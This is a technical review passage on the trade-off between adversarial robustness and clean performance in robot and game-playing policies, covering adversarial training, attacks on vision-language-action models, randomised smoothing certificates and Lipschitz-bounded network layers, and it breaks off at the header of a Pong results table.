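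This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it does not compare the network with one trained ordinarily. A network with a loss of 0.05 inside the domains and 0.2 outside satisfies the theorem even if ordinary training would also have given 0.2 outside. A second, more useful argument is that any new error must lie close to a domain if distant examples do not affect each other and retraining adds no errors of its own. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed.) The right movement changes from forward to something else at the edge of a domain, so over-smoothing would cause errors in the same place.

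| Network and training | Accuracy on training data, % | Clean accuracy on new data, % | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 99.7 | 98.4 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 1 | 52.0 under attack | 92.8 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 2 | 32.5 under attack | 71.9 | 18 misread gestures |
| Following, ordinary | 98.8 | 84.7 | 7 of 7 scenarios |
| Following, level 1 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 5 of 7 scenarios |
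| Following, level 2 | 97.1 | 73.4 | 4 of 7 scenarios |
| Following, level 3 | 57.3 | 53.2 | 0 of 7 scenarios |

Guessing among three classes gives about 33 per cent accuracy. The gesture network trained at ε = 2 had therefore lost much of its clean accuracy without becoming robust, even on the images it trained on. An over-smoothed network should have given the same answers under attack. A more likely cause is that Lechner and colleagues trained only the last few layers, which left the earlier ones as sensitive as before. They took the spread of the 18 mistakes over all seven scenarios as a sign of transient errors. The spread is consistent with that, but an error is transient only if the network is also right on every neighbouring input, which cannot be determined from a count of mistakes.

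The following network failed as the second argument predicts. At levels 1 and 2 it failed only while driving forward, close to the edge of the safety domains. The ordinary network passed every scenario, though an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven passes and five could be luck, but luck can't explain the complete failure at level 3.

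The safety requirement alone does not explain these losses. A short program could satisfy all three levels by taking the ordinary network's choice and blocking forward movement whenever a middle ray reads less than 20 centimetres. It would copy the demonstrations as well as the ordinary network does, provided that none of them drives forward from inside a domain, as the theorem assumes. But the program switches abruptly in response to one ray out of 541, and a network trained with loose interval bounds may not learn such a switch. Over-smoothing is a plausible explanation at level 3, where the network could not fit the demonstrations. At levels 1 and 2, it fitted them almost perfectly but lost accuracy on new scans, so poor generalisation explains those results better.

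### Larger networks and newer training methods

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023), tested whether newer techniques would change the earlier conclusion. The researchers trained 456 networks for three tasks. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions in place of ReLU, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training to improve generalisation.

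In the first task, a network learned from a human driver to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image, then steered a car in a simulator. For each network and each training budget from 0 to 8 brightness steps, the researchers ran 100 drives in each of four conditions and counted how often the car left the road. The conditions were summer and winter, which training had covered, and autumn and night, which it had not. Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter drives. At the larger training budgets, no network drove safely.

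A convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters withstood heavy adversarial training better than one with 440,000, which fits the capacity explanation. A vision transformer with only 2 million also did well, so size was not the only factor. These results are crash counts from undisturbed driving, so they show how much robust training worsened that driving but not how much safer it made the car under attack.

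The gesture results include both clean and attacked accuracy. This time the researchers trained every layer and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured clean accuracy on 459 newly collected images and attacked accuracy on the older validation images. The attack used several gradient steps and a budget of 8.

| Network (parameters) | Training | Attacked accuracy, % | Clean accuracy, % |
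|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million) | Ordinary | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| ResNet50 | ε = 2 | 55.3 | 76.0 |
| ResNet50 | ε = 4 | 77.0 | 68.6 |
| ResNet152 (58 million) | Ordinary | 4.4 | 87.2 |
| ResNet152 | ε = 4 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ResNet152 | ε = 4 with AWP | 78.0 | 67.3 |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | Ordinary | 0.8 | 94.1 |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 20.8 | 85.9 |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
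| ViT-Large | ε = 8 with AWP | 89.7 | 88.9 |

The ResNets are convolutional networks and the ViTs are vision transformers. The accuracies with and without an attack come from different sets of images, so a network can score higher under attack, as ResNet50 does at ε = 4.

The two versions of ViT-Large trained at ε = 8 give the clearest evidence on the cause of the loss. They have the same size and budget, but AWP raised clean accuracy from 47.2 to 88.9 per cent and accuracy under attack from 58.0 to 89.7 per cent. The network was therefore capable of much higher accuracy than adversarial training alone had achieved, and robustness to this attack did not require poor clean accuracy. Stalled training or poor generalisation must explain most of the loss in the version trained without AWP.

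The ResNet results also suggest that a shortage of parameters was not the problem. At ε = 4, the largest ResNet had lower accuracy than the smallest on both measures. At ε = 8, both larger ResNets had a clean accuracy of 41.7 per cent, and this barely varied between seeds. Idle gestures made up 41.4 per cent of the test images, so these networks probably learned to answer "idle" every time. A constant answer is the smoothest possible function, but ViT-Large's results show that the task did not require one.

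The third task again used the laser scans and the safety domains. Widening the networks with a guarantee from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised their clean accuracy from 76.3 to 78.5 per cent at level 2 and from 51.8 to 53.9 per cent at level 3. The same widening raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 83.2 to 85.2 per cent, so the gap barely changed, which is evidence against limited capacity as its cause. None of the networks with a guarantee passed 80 per cent, the level that earlier tests on the robot suggested was necessary. The researchers reported no accuracy under attack because the guarantee takes its place.

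### How many attacks would justify the loss

The abstract of the follow-up states that the damage to clean accuracy "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". The paper does not calculate this comparison or estimate how often a robot would face an attack. Its introduction instead describes the loss from adversarial training as about ten times as large as the improvements from the newer techniques, which are a few percentage points.

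The ratio of the remaining loss to the gain from widening the network also varies. At safety level 2, the widest network scored 2.2 points above the narrowest but 6.7 points below its ordinary counterpart, a ratio of about 3. At level 3, it scored 2.1 points above the narrowest and 31.3 points below its ordinary counterpart, a ratio of about 15. For ViT-Large, AWP recovered the whole loss.

Whether robustness is worth its cost depends on the share of decisions that an adversary attacks. Call this share q. If robust training lowers clean accuracy by C points and raises attacked accuracy by A points, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when qA > (1 − q)C, which means

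q > C/(A + C).

If the clean loss were ten times the gain in robustness, q, the share of decisions made under attack, would have to exceed 10/11, or 91 per cent, for robustness training to improve overall accuracy. The gesture results give much lower thresholds. For ResNet50 at ε = 2, the loss is 17.5 points and the gain is 53.0, so the threshold is about 25 per cent. The most robust network, ViT-Large with AWP, loses 5.2 points and gains 88.9 compared with the most accurate ordinary one, ViT-Small. That puts the threshold at 5.5 per cent, or about one decision in 18. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.6 per cent.

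These thresholds are rough, because the two accuracies come from different images and a stronger attack would reduce the gain. They also treat every mistake as independent, but a robot that misreads too many gestures is useless however well it resists attacks. If nobody attacks the robot, q is zero and the more accurate network is better. Lechner and colleagues' practical advice is therefore reasonable for most robots of the time, but their figures do not support the order-of-magnitude claim.

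### Brightness, blur and a shifted view

Robots encounter changes in lighting and camera position far more often than adversarial attacks. In the driving experiment, adversarial training made every network perform worse in conditions missing from the training data, especially in autumn. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports a similar problem in Atari games.

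Korkmaz applied six simple changes to the screen: altered brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, blurring, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a change of perspective. She measured the damage as

(clean score − changed score)/(clean score − lowest possible score),

so 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse. Ordinarily trained policies were already fragile. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997, and a shift of one pixel in each direction 0.985. In JamesBond, Riverraid and TimePilot, the six changes caused damage of between 0.58 and 0.97.

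She then compared ordinary training with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty and with RADIAL in two games, using changes of the same strength.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary / penalty / RADIAL | Pong: ordinary / penalty / RADIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 / 0.881 / 0.959 | 0.996 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 / 0.960 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
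| Perspective | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 0.992 / 1.000 |
| Blurring | 0.983 / 0.003 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.805 / 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.992 | 0.990 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |

Almost every policy in the table collapses, so it is weak evidence that ordinary training is more robust. The one large difference favours the smoothness penalty, which made the BankHeist policy almost immune to blurring. Korkmaz bases her case for ordinary training on further tests in which she varied the strength of each change. When she added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness, the adversarially trained policy collapsed, while the ordinary one lost almost nothing.

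Specialisation fits this collapse better than over-smoothing does. An over-smoothed policy reacts too little to what it observes, but this one reacted strongly to a slightly brighter screen that called for no change of action. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies to withstand changes of up to one brightness step per pixel. If Korkmaz's values are on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an addition of 3.1 exceeds that limit, so the policies were not trained to withstand it. Shifting or rotating the picture also changes many pixels by far more than one step.

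This explains why robust training might not help with such changes, but not why it would do harm. Korkmaz's explanation for the harm is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine, rapidly varying detail, so training against them may leave the policy more sensitive to broad patterns, such as overall brightness. The policy's immunity to blurring, which removes fine detail, fits this explanation. The result for compression artefacts fits less well, because compression also removes fine detail but caused damage of 0.960 to the same policy.

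Smoothness could still contribute indirectly. If the penalty pushes the scores of different actions closer together, a change outside the budget can put the wrong action ahead by shifting the scores less. To test this, researchers could measure how far the best action's score leads the others in both kinds of policy, and how much each kind of change reduces that lead. Korkmaz also mentions her earlier finding that adversarially trained policies share some adversarial directions with ordinary ones, so robust training may leave some of the original weaknesses in place as well as adding new ones.

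### Vision-language-action models

Since 2025, much of the work on robust robots has moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These models are accurate but fragile. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests several of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. A leading model, π0.5, completed 56 per cent of tasks when the images were disturbed. This was about 58 per cent of its clean success rate, which implies a clean rate of about 97 per cent.

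Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked such models in simulation with a square patch that replaces about 5 per cent of the camera image. To defend OpenVLA, a widely used open model, they retrained only its visual encoder, the part that converts an image into the numbers on which the rest of the network works. With E for the new encoder, E₀ for the original, v for a clean image and v′ for the same image with a patch, they minimised

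½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images unchanged, and the second pulls its output on patched images toward that same output. The table gives success rates, converted from the published failure rates. The attacked figure is the lowest success rate across three kinds of adversarial patch.

| LIBERO tasks | Original: clean / attacked, % | Retrained encoder: clean / attacked, % |
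|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 / 0 | 82.1 / 34.6 |
| Object | 88.0 / 0 | 82.7 / 41.2 |
| Goal | 73.1 / 0 | 77.2 / 8.4 |
| Long | 51.9 / 0 | 51.0 / 2.6 |

Clean success fell by only about 1.5 points on average, and it rose on the Goal tasks. The original encoder supplied the targets, much as an ordinary classifier supplies labels in robust self-training, and this probably prevented the larger losses seen in Lechner and colleagues' robots. However, the protection is weak on the Goal and Long tasks, so the small clean loss there came with little gain in robustness. Against a patch of random noise, which is closer to an ordinary obstruction, average success rose from 53 to 73 per cent, almost the clean rate. Unlike the robustness in Korkmaz's Atari policies, this improvement carried over from adversarial patches to random ones, but both kinds of patch were the same size.

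In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model against whatever noise in its recorded actions most increases the training loss, and also require similar actions for disturbed and undisturbed inputs. The abstract reports average gains of 12.6 points for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and 10.4 points for OpenVLA across 17 kinds of disturbance, but gives no clean success rate. They compare the training against action noise to label smoothing, which makes a network less certain of any single answer, so clean results on tasks that need precise or abrupt movements would be especially informative.

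A success rate under attack is equally hard to interpret by itself. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in only 10 per cent of clean trials. Two standard attacks raised its success rate by 28 and 33 percentage points, apparently because they disrupted whatever the model had been doing wrong. The paper excludes this task from its comparisons.

The clearest case of over-smoothing in a robot comes from training against changes in lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a coloured spotlight at the workspace and searched for the height, colour and brightness that caused the most failures. In simulation, this attack cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, from 81.2 per cent to zero on the Spatial tasks. They then retrained the model on images with randomly altered hue, saturation,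 brightness, contrast and sharpness. They call this adversarial training, although they sampled the changes at random instead of searching for the worst one. The retrained model succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time without the attack and 78.8 per cent with it.

The defence seemed to reduce clean performance very little because the benchmark rarely requires a robot to tell objects apart by colour. When Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the images, the original model failed every Spatial task, but the retrained one succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time. They also tested the models on a real robot arm, asking for either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, with 80 trials for each model under each lighting condition.

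| SmolVLA on the real arm | Clean success, % | Success under the spotlight, % |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All properties varied | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Hue kept fixed | 95.0 | 88.8 |

The second model's percentages correspond to 39 successes and 37 trials in which it grasped the wrong ball, about what chance would give. Its training varied hue over the full colour circle, which can turn a red ball blue while the recorded action stays the same. The model therefore learned to act the same way in two situations that need different actions, which is over-smoothing in the strict sense. Pang and colleagues described the same fault in image classification, where the training target is flatter than the true answer.

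The second model was too smooth, but only in the direction of hue, because the researchers had chosen too broad a set of changes. The network had enough capacity, since the third model was the same size. The spotlight did not make the loss unavoidable either, because keeping hue fixed gave better results with and without the spotlight. Something similar may happen with cameras. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) cites research in which adversarial training of models with several views led to "view collapse".

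Results for π0.5 on the same task are less clear. Clean success was 47.5 per cent without a defence, 40.0 per cent with all properties varied and 51.3 per cent with hue fixed. With 80 trials, these differences could be due to chance. Even without a defence, the model usually failed by picking the wrong colour, so it had little ability to distinguish colours that a defence could reduce. A harder test with SmolVLA used red and pink objects, whose hues are close together. The model trained with fixed hue succeeded in 82.5 per cent of clean trials and 72.5 per cent of trials under the spotlight, while the model trained with varied hue succeeded in 50.0 per cent of trials in normal light.

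## Averaging decisions over random noise, 2021 to 2026

Watanabe and colleagues chose the colour changes themselves, so they could tell in which direction their robot's policy had become too smooth. The loss is even easier to trace with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each observation, usually many times over, and then acts on the average of the resulting decisions or on a vote among them. Unlike smoothness penalties and bounded networks, this method doesn't restrict the network itself, which can stay as sharp as ordinary training made it. The noise is normally Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every number in the observation.

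### A sharp switch under noise

Take a policy that observes one number x and outputs −1 if x is negative and +1 if it is positive. Under noise, it outputs +1 with probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its average action is therefore

2Φ(x/σ) − 1.

| Noise σ | Average action at x = 0.1 | Steepest slope | Width of the strip where the action is wrong by more than 0.1 |
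|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Unlimited | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.66 |

With σ = 0.2, the averaged policy has a steepest slope of 4, like the earlier policy with a Lipschitz bound, and misses the best actions at x = −0.05 and x = +0.05 by the same 0.8. More training cannot remove this error, because the abrupt step already gives the steepest average possible for actions between −1 and +1.

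Averaging helps against some attacks and hurts against others. Suppose the adversary can shift x by up to 0.05. If the true value of x is 0.02, the adversary can report −0.03. The abrupt policy then outputs −1 instead of 1, an error of 2, while the averaged policy with σ = 0.2 outputs −0.12, an error of 1.12. If the true value is 0.1, no permitted attack changes the abrupt policy's output, but the averaged policy has an error of 0.62 even without an attack.

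Taking a vote over the noisy copies avoids this loss. At x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, the policy chooses +1 for 69 per cent of the copies, so +1 wins, and the switch between actions stays exactly at zero. The median of the noisy actions is also +1. But voting can remove small details from the policy. If +1 is the best action only between −0.1 and 0.1, then even at x = 0 only 38 per cent of the noisy copies fall in that range, and +1 never wins the vote. With σ = 0.05, 95 per cent do, and the vote preserves the detail.

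### Guarantees for single actions

The main attraction of randomised smoothing is that it comes with a guarantee, whatever network is underneath. For a vote in which the leading action has a share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the winner. This length is the certified radius. In the example, shares of 0.69 and 0.31 give a radius of 0.1, which is exactly the distance from x = 0.1 to the switching point. With σ = 0.05, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and the radius is again 0.1. Here the vote makes the policy no more robust than it was, but it proves how robust it is.

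Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, averaged the network's score for each action over the noise, instead of using votes, and chose the action with the highest average. They rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1 for use in the formula. They note that more noise (a larger σ) makes the averages steadier but also brings the top two averages closer together, which eventually shrinks the radius.

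The rescaling requires the lowest and highest scores the network could ever give, which Wu and colleagues estimated from a sample of states. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) shows that the radius depends heavily on this estimate. With averages of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, the radius is 0.086 if scores range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if they range from −10 to 10. An estimated range that is too narrow therefore overstates the guarantee. Voting avoids this problem because it doesn't require a score range.

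Even with votes, the guarantees are small. Sun and colleagues certified average radii between 0.05 and 0.11 in three Atari games, but the usual Atari budget of one brightness step per pixel allows a distance of up to 0.33.

### Guarantees for a whole episode

If every action in an episode is certified, the return is safe too, but a single uncertified action removes that guarantee. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total return directly and lets individual actions change. Its policy acts on one noisy copy of each observation, without averaging. In the example with σ = 0.2, it would choose the wrong action at x = 0.1 about 31 per cent of the time.

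The standard proof for images does not apply to an episode. It compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true image and one on the attacked image. In an episode, an adversary can infer something about the noise in the last reading from the policy's action, such as steering the car left, and choose the next perturbation accordingly. Later perturbations then depend on earlier noise, so the noisy observations taken together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian.

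Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way gives the adversary no advantage in the worst case. The most damaging possibility is equivalent to spending the whole budget on one number at the first step. Let B be the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together, and p the probability that the noisy policy reaches some target return without an attack. Under any attack, that probability is still at least

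Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

If a policy reaches the target in 95 per cent of undisturbed episodes, an adversary with B = σ can reduce this to no lower than 74 per cent, and one with B = 2σ to no lower than 36 per cent. The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. An adversary that spreads B = σ evenly over 100 steps can apply a perturbation of σ/10 at each step, but over 10,000 steps it can apply only σ/100.

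Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for balancing a pole on a cart and for a version of Pong that ends after one goal. In both, the guaranteed return was higher than what an undefended policy earned under attack. The method failed on full games of Pong, which last until one side has 21 goals. The formula accounts for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas a lost rally in Pong barely affects the next. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the loss is exactly as large as the formula allows, so the formula cannot be improved without assumptions about the task.

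Wu and colleagues also certify the return, and one of their methods searches through the action changes an attack could cause. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead computes a lower bound on the mean return directly by solving an optimisation problem.

### Why smoothed game players lost

A robustness guarantee is of little use if the policy's clean return is low. Sun and colleagues found that smoothing had badly reduced the clean returns of DQN policies. They also found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of smoothed policies because the attacks did not account for the added noise. In Freeway, their own smoothed policy scored 32.0 out of 34.0 under an ordinary gradient attack, but only 6.6 under an attack that accounted for the noise.

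Their remedy, S-DQN, places a denoiser in front of an already trained network, which stays fixed while the denoiser is trained. The denoiser is a second network trained to restore the original image from a noisy copy. One term of its training loss compares the restored image with the original, and the other compares the score Q(s, a) computed from the restored image with the usual DQN target, computed from clean images. When the system acts, it denoises each noisy copy and counts the highest-scoring action for that copy as one vote.

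The table gives clean returns, then returns under a gradient attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.05, about 13 brightness steps. The attack accounts for the noise in policies that use it.

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0 | 48,320 / 0 |
| Ordinary DQN, noise only when acting | −20.8 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 0 | 29,640 / 0 |
| Smoothness penalty | 21.0 / −21.0 | 30.0 / 18.8 | 46,680 / 100 |
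| Smoothness penalty, noise only when acting | −21.0 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 22.8 | 18,520 / 560 |
| S-DQN | 20.4 / 18.4 | 34.0 / 6.6 | 47,480 / 0 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 21.0 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 32.0 | 39,380 / 13,020 |

The ordinary network in the second row collapsed because it had not been trained on noisy images, not because of over-smoothing. S-DQN used the same amount of noise (σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway, 0.05 in RoadRunner) and recovered almost all of the clean return. In Freeway, four networks all scored exactly 22.2 when first given noisy images, perhaps because each repeated one action regardless of what was on the screen. The lower RoadRunner score in the last row comes from RADIAL, which scored 39,620 without smoothing.

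These comparisons are less informative about the method of Kumar and colleagues. Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothing as applied only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues also trained their policies with noise. Without the denoiser, S-DQN scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, but it trained for only 300,000 frames. Kumar and colleagues trained for 10 million steps and obtained a useful policy for one-goal Pong, so S-DQN's low scores don't show that DQN cannot learn from noisy images.

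More noise eventually reduces the clean return even with a denoiser. The next table shows S-DQN's clean return and its return under attack with a budget of 0.03.

| Noise σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 / −20.8 | 34.0 / 0 | 45,180 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 / 18.6 | 33.6 / 6.8 | 47,480 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 20.4 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 28.0 | 39,200 / 620 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 26.4 / 25.2 | 16,860 / 4,680 |

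Over-smoothing is a plausible cause of the losses at σ = 0.15. Heavy noise hides small objects, so the policy has to act the same way on screens that differ only in those objects, just as the vote in the earlier example erased a narrow range. In RoadRunner, the clean score at this noise level is about two thirds below its best. But a denoiser that needed longer training would produce the same pattern, and each score is an average over only five games.

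The attacks in these tables are also far larger than the guarantees cover. Sun and colleagues certify the return over a full game for perturbations of length up to 0.005 per frame, enough to change one pixel by one brightness step. Within that limit, S-DQN's guaranteed return is 14 in Pong and 28 in Freeway.

### Smoothed robots

PPO policies for robots tolerate noise better, so Sun and colleagues needed no denoiser for S-PPO, which uses the median action over several noisy copies of the observation during and after training. They chose the median because extreme values hardly affect it, so a few copies are enough. Another advantage, as the step example shows, is that a median can still switch abruptly, unlike an average.

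Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest return across four attacks, two of them learned. The noise has σ = 0.2, and the attack budget is 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah and 0.075 for the others.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Noise only when acting | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4301 / 275 | 3582 / 401 | 4552 / 944 |
| Hopper | 3321 / 695 | 3211 / 707 | 3583 / 995 |
| Humanoid | 4913 / 153 | 4875 / 153 | 6956 / 265 |
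| Ant | 6141 / −1817 | 6106 / −1817 | 5654 / 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 5371 / −489 | 5272 / −490 | 5140 / 2648 |

Training with noise lowered the clean return by 8 per cent on Ant and 4 per cent on HalfCheetah, and raised it on the other three robots. The Humanoid policy earned a return of 6785 under one learned attack but only 265 under the other.

Sun and colleagues also combined S-PPO with other robust training methods. One was ATLA, which trains the policy together with a learned adversary. In PA-ATLA, the adversary chooses the direction in which to push the action. The researchers estimated how far each policy's action could move per unit of perturbation length. A test of over-smoothing would need to measure the policy's actual slope, and this estimate comes close.

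| Added to S-PPO | Hopper: slope | Hopper: clean / attacked | Walker2d: slope | Walker2d: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 0.7 | 2894 / 1523 | 1.4 | 4566 / 4026 |
| WocaR | 0.8 | 2335 / 1053 | 1.1 | 4363 / 3867 |
| Nothing | 1.6 | 3583 / 995 | 2.9 | 4552 / 944 |
| RADIAL | 2.3 | 3756 / 1212 | 8.7 | 2117 / 689 |
| PA-ATLA | 8.4 | 3737 / 1655 | 3.9 | 4407 / 144 |
| ATLA | 9.0 | 3770 / 1752 | 4.2 | 4897 / 2170 |

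On Hopper, the two smoothest policies have the lowest clean returns, as expected from over-smoothing. They are not the most robust either, since both ATLA versions did better with and without an attack. The noise probably did not cause the low clean returns, because raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 in plain S-PPO increased Hopper's clean return from 3392 to 3642. The penalties in the first two methods are a more likely cause. Without any noise, the smoothness penalty had already lowered the clean return to 2772, but WocaR alone had reached 3652.

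On Walker2d, by contrast, the two smoothest policies are by far the most robust, and their clean returns are close to or above that of ordinary PPO. The steepest policy has the lowest clean return. So a degree of smoothness that does not hurt clean return on one robot may hurt it on another, even when both tasks are to move forward on legs. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers six methods and two robots, but each entry comes from a policy with median performance among 15 training runs.

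On Hopper, the ATLA policy had a clean return of 3770 and an attacked return of 1752. None of the eight methods in Andam and colleagues' comparison matched that combination. But Andam and colleagues used many more learned attackers, which might have lowered the ATLA policy's attacked return further.

Smoothing a trained policy does not stop the training itself from making it too cautious. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained policies to value steady returns, using an objective that is approximately

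mean return − (|β|/2) × variance of the return.

With |β| = 0.1, a policy with a mean return of 110 and a variance of 100 is worth 105, more than a policy that always earns 100. With |β| = 0.3, it is worth only 95, less than the steady policy. In their experiments, some risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed return, particularly for large perturbation budgets, but too much lowered it again, which they attribute to overly conservative policies. The guaranteed return can never exceed what the smoothed policy earns without an attack, so if risk aversion lowers that clean return enough, the guarantee falls too.

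## Policies with a bounded rate of change, 2021 to 2026

Randomised smoothing smooths a network's decisions afterwards, without making the network itself smoother. A designer can instead build the network so that its Lipschitz constant stays within a chosen bound whatever its weights are. Such networks allow the most direct test of over-smoothing. The experimenter sets the bound, trains the policy normally, with no adversary or penalty, and observes the effect on clean return. Barbara and colleagues used PPO to do this for a swinging pendulum and for Pong.

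### How a layer enforces its bound

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, applies an activation function such as ReLU or tanh to each resulting number, and passes the result to the next layer. Common activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so each layer multiplies a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. If every norm is 1, the bound is 1, and scaling the output by 20 raises the bound to 20.

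Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This sets the matrix's largest stretch to 1 but doesn't control how much it stretches inputs in other directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 1 and its second by 0.3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the calculated bound is 1, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.3. If the designer then scales the output by 20, the bound is 20 but the policy's slope is only 6. Two more such layers would reduce the slope to 1.8. The designer chose 20 because it gave enough protection, so any clean return lost by reducing the slope from 20 to 6 is an unnecessary loss.

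Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers divide each column i of a free matrix A by the square root of Σⱼ |AᵀA|ᵢⱼ. This sum measures how much column i overlaps with all the columns, including itself. (The formula printed by Barbara and colleagues multiplies by the root instead, which would not give a bound.) Training then tends to bring all the stretching factors close to 1.

Cayley layers make every factor exactly 1. From a free square matrix P they compute A = P − Pᵀ and then

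W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

This W preserves the length of every vector, so multiplying by it cannot shrink the signal from the previous layer. The activation functions can still flatten the signal, and the calculated bound does not account for this.

Sandwich layers bound the weights and the activation function together. With σ now standing for the activation function, the layer is

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

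where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. In a layer with a single unit, all of these are plain numbers. The slope is then at most 2AB, which can never exceed A² + B² = 1. Ψ cancels out of the slope but changes the shape of the function. With A = B = 1/√2, b = 0 and tanh as the activation, as in the pendulum policies, setting Ψ = 1 gives tanh(x), and setting Ψ = 0.1 gives 0.1 tanh(10x). Both have a steepest slope of 1, but tanh(x) needs a distance of about 3 from zero to level off, and 0.1 tanh(10x) needs only 0.3. A Sandwich network can therefore use its permitted slope for fine detail that layers with a spectral norm of 1 would blur.

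### The pendulum

In the pendulum task, a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly must swing it upright and hold it there. The reward at each step is

−(α² + 0.1α̇² + 0.001u²),

where α is the angle from upright, α̇ the speed of rotation and u the torque, which the motor limits to between −1 and +1. Full torque costs only as much as a tilt of about 0.03 radians, so there is little reason to use less. The unbounded network learned to reverse its torque across sharp boundaries, as the best policy does.

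A Sandwich network with a bound of 4 visibly softened these boundaries, yet its final reward was −157, compared with −153 for the unbounded network. It was also much more robust. Unlike the unbounded policy, it could still keep the pendulum upright when its observations were delayed by 0.1 seconds, or when an attacker could move them by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.11. The attack was strong because the simulator is differentiable, so the attacker could follow the gradient of the reward itself over 50 steps at a time. But the bound of 4 limited the resulting change in torque to at most 0.44, out of a range of 2.

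Barbara and colleagues trained ten policies for each bound. Robustness improved steadily as the bound tightened. Almost all the bounded policies reached about the same clean reward, but a bound of 3 harmed performance. They attribute this to over-smoothing, reasoning that the optimal policy is not smooth, so a tight enough bound probably excludes every good policy.

A blurred switch is unlikely to explain such an abrupt change by itself, because going from −1 to +1 takes a distance of 0.5 at a slope of 4 and only 0.67 at a slope of 3. The slope needed to balance the pendulum may matter more. Gravity pulls the pendulum over harder the further it leans from upright, so the corrective torque has to grow faster with the tilt than gravity's pull does. A policy whose slope is below that threshold cannot balance the pendulum. Training could also have contributed, because the researchers tuned the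 learning settings for the unbounded network and reused them for the bounded ones.

### Pong with four kinds of layer

For Pong, Barbara and colleagues trained four policies for each combination of layer and bound. They estimated each policy's actual slope as the steepest change they could find. Each cell gives this measured slope, then the clean score out of 21.

| Stated bound | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
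|---|---|---|---|---|
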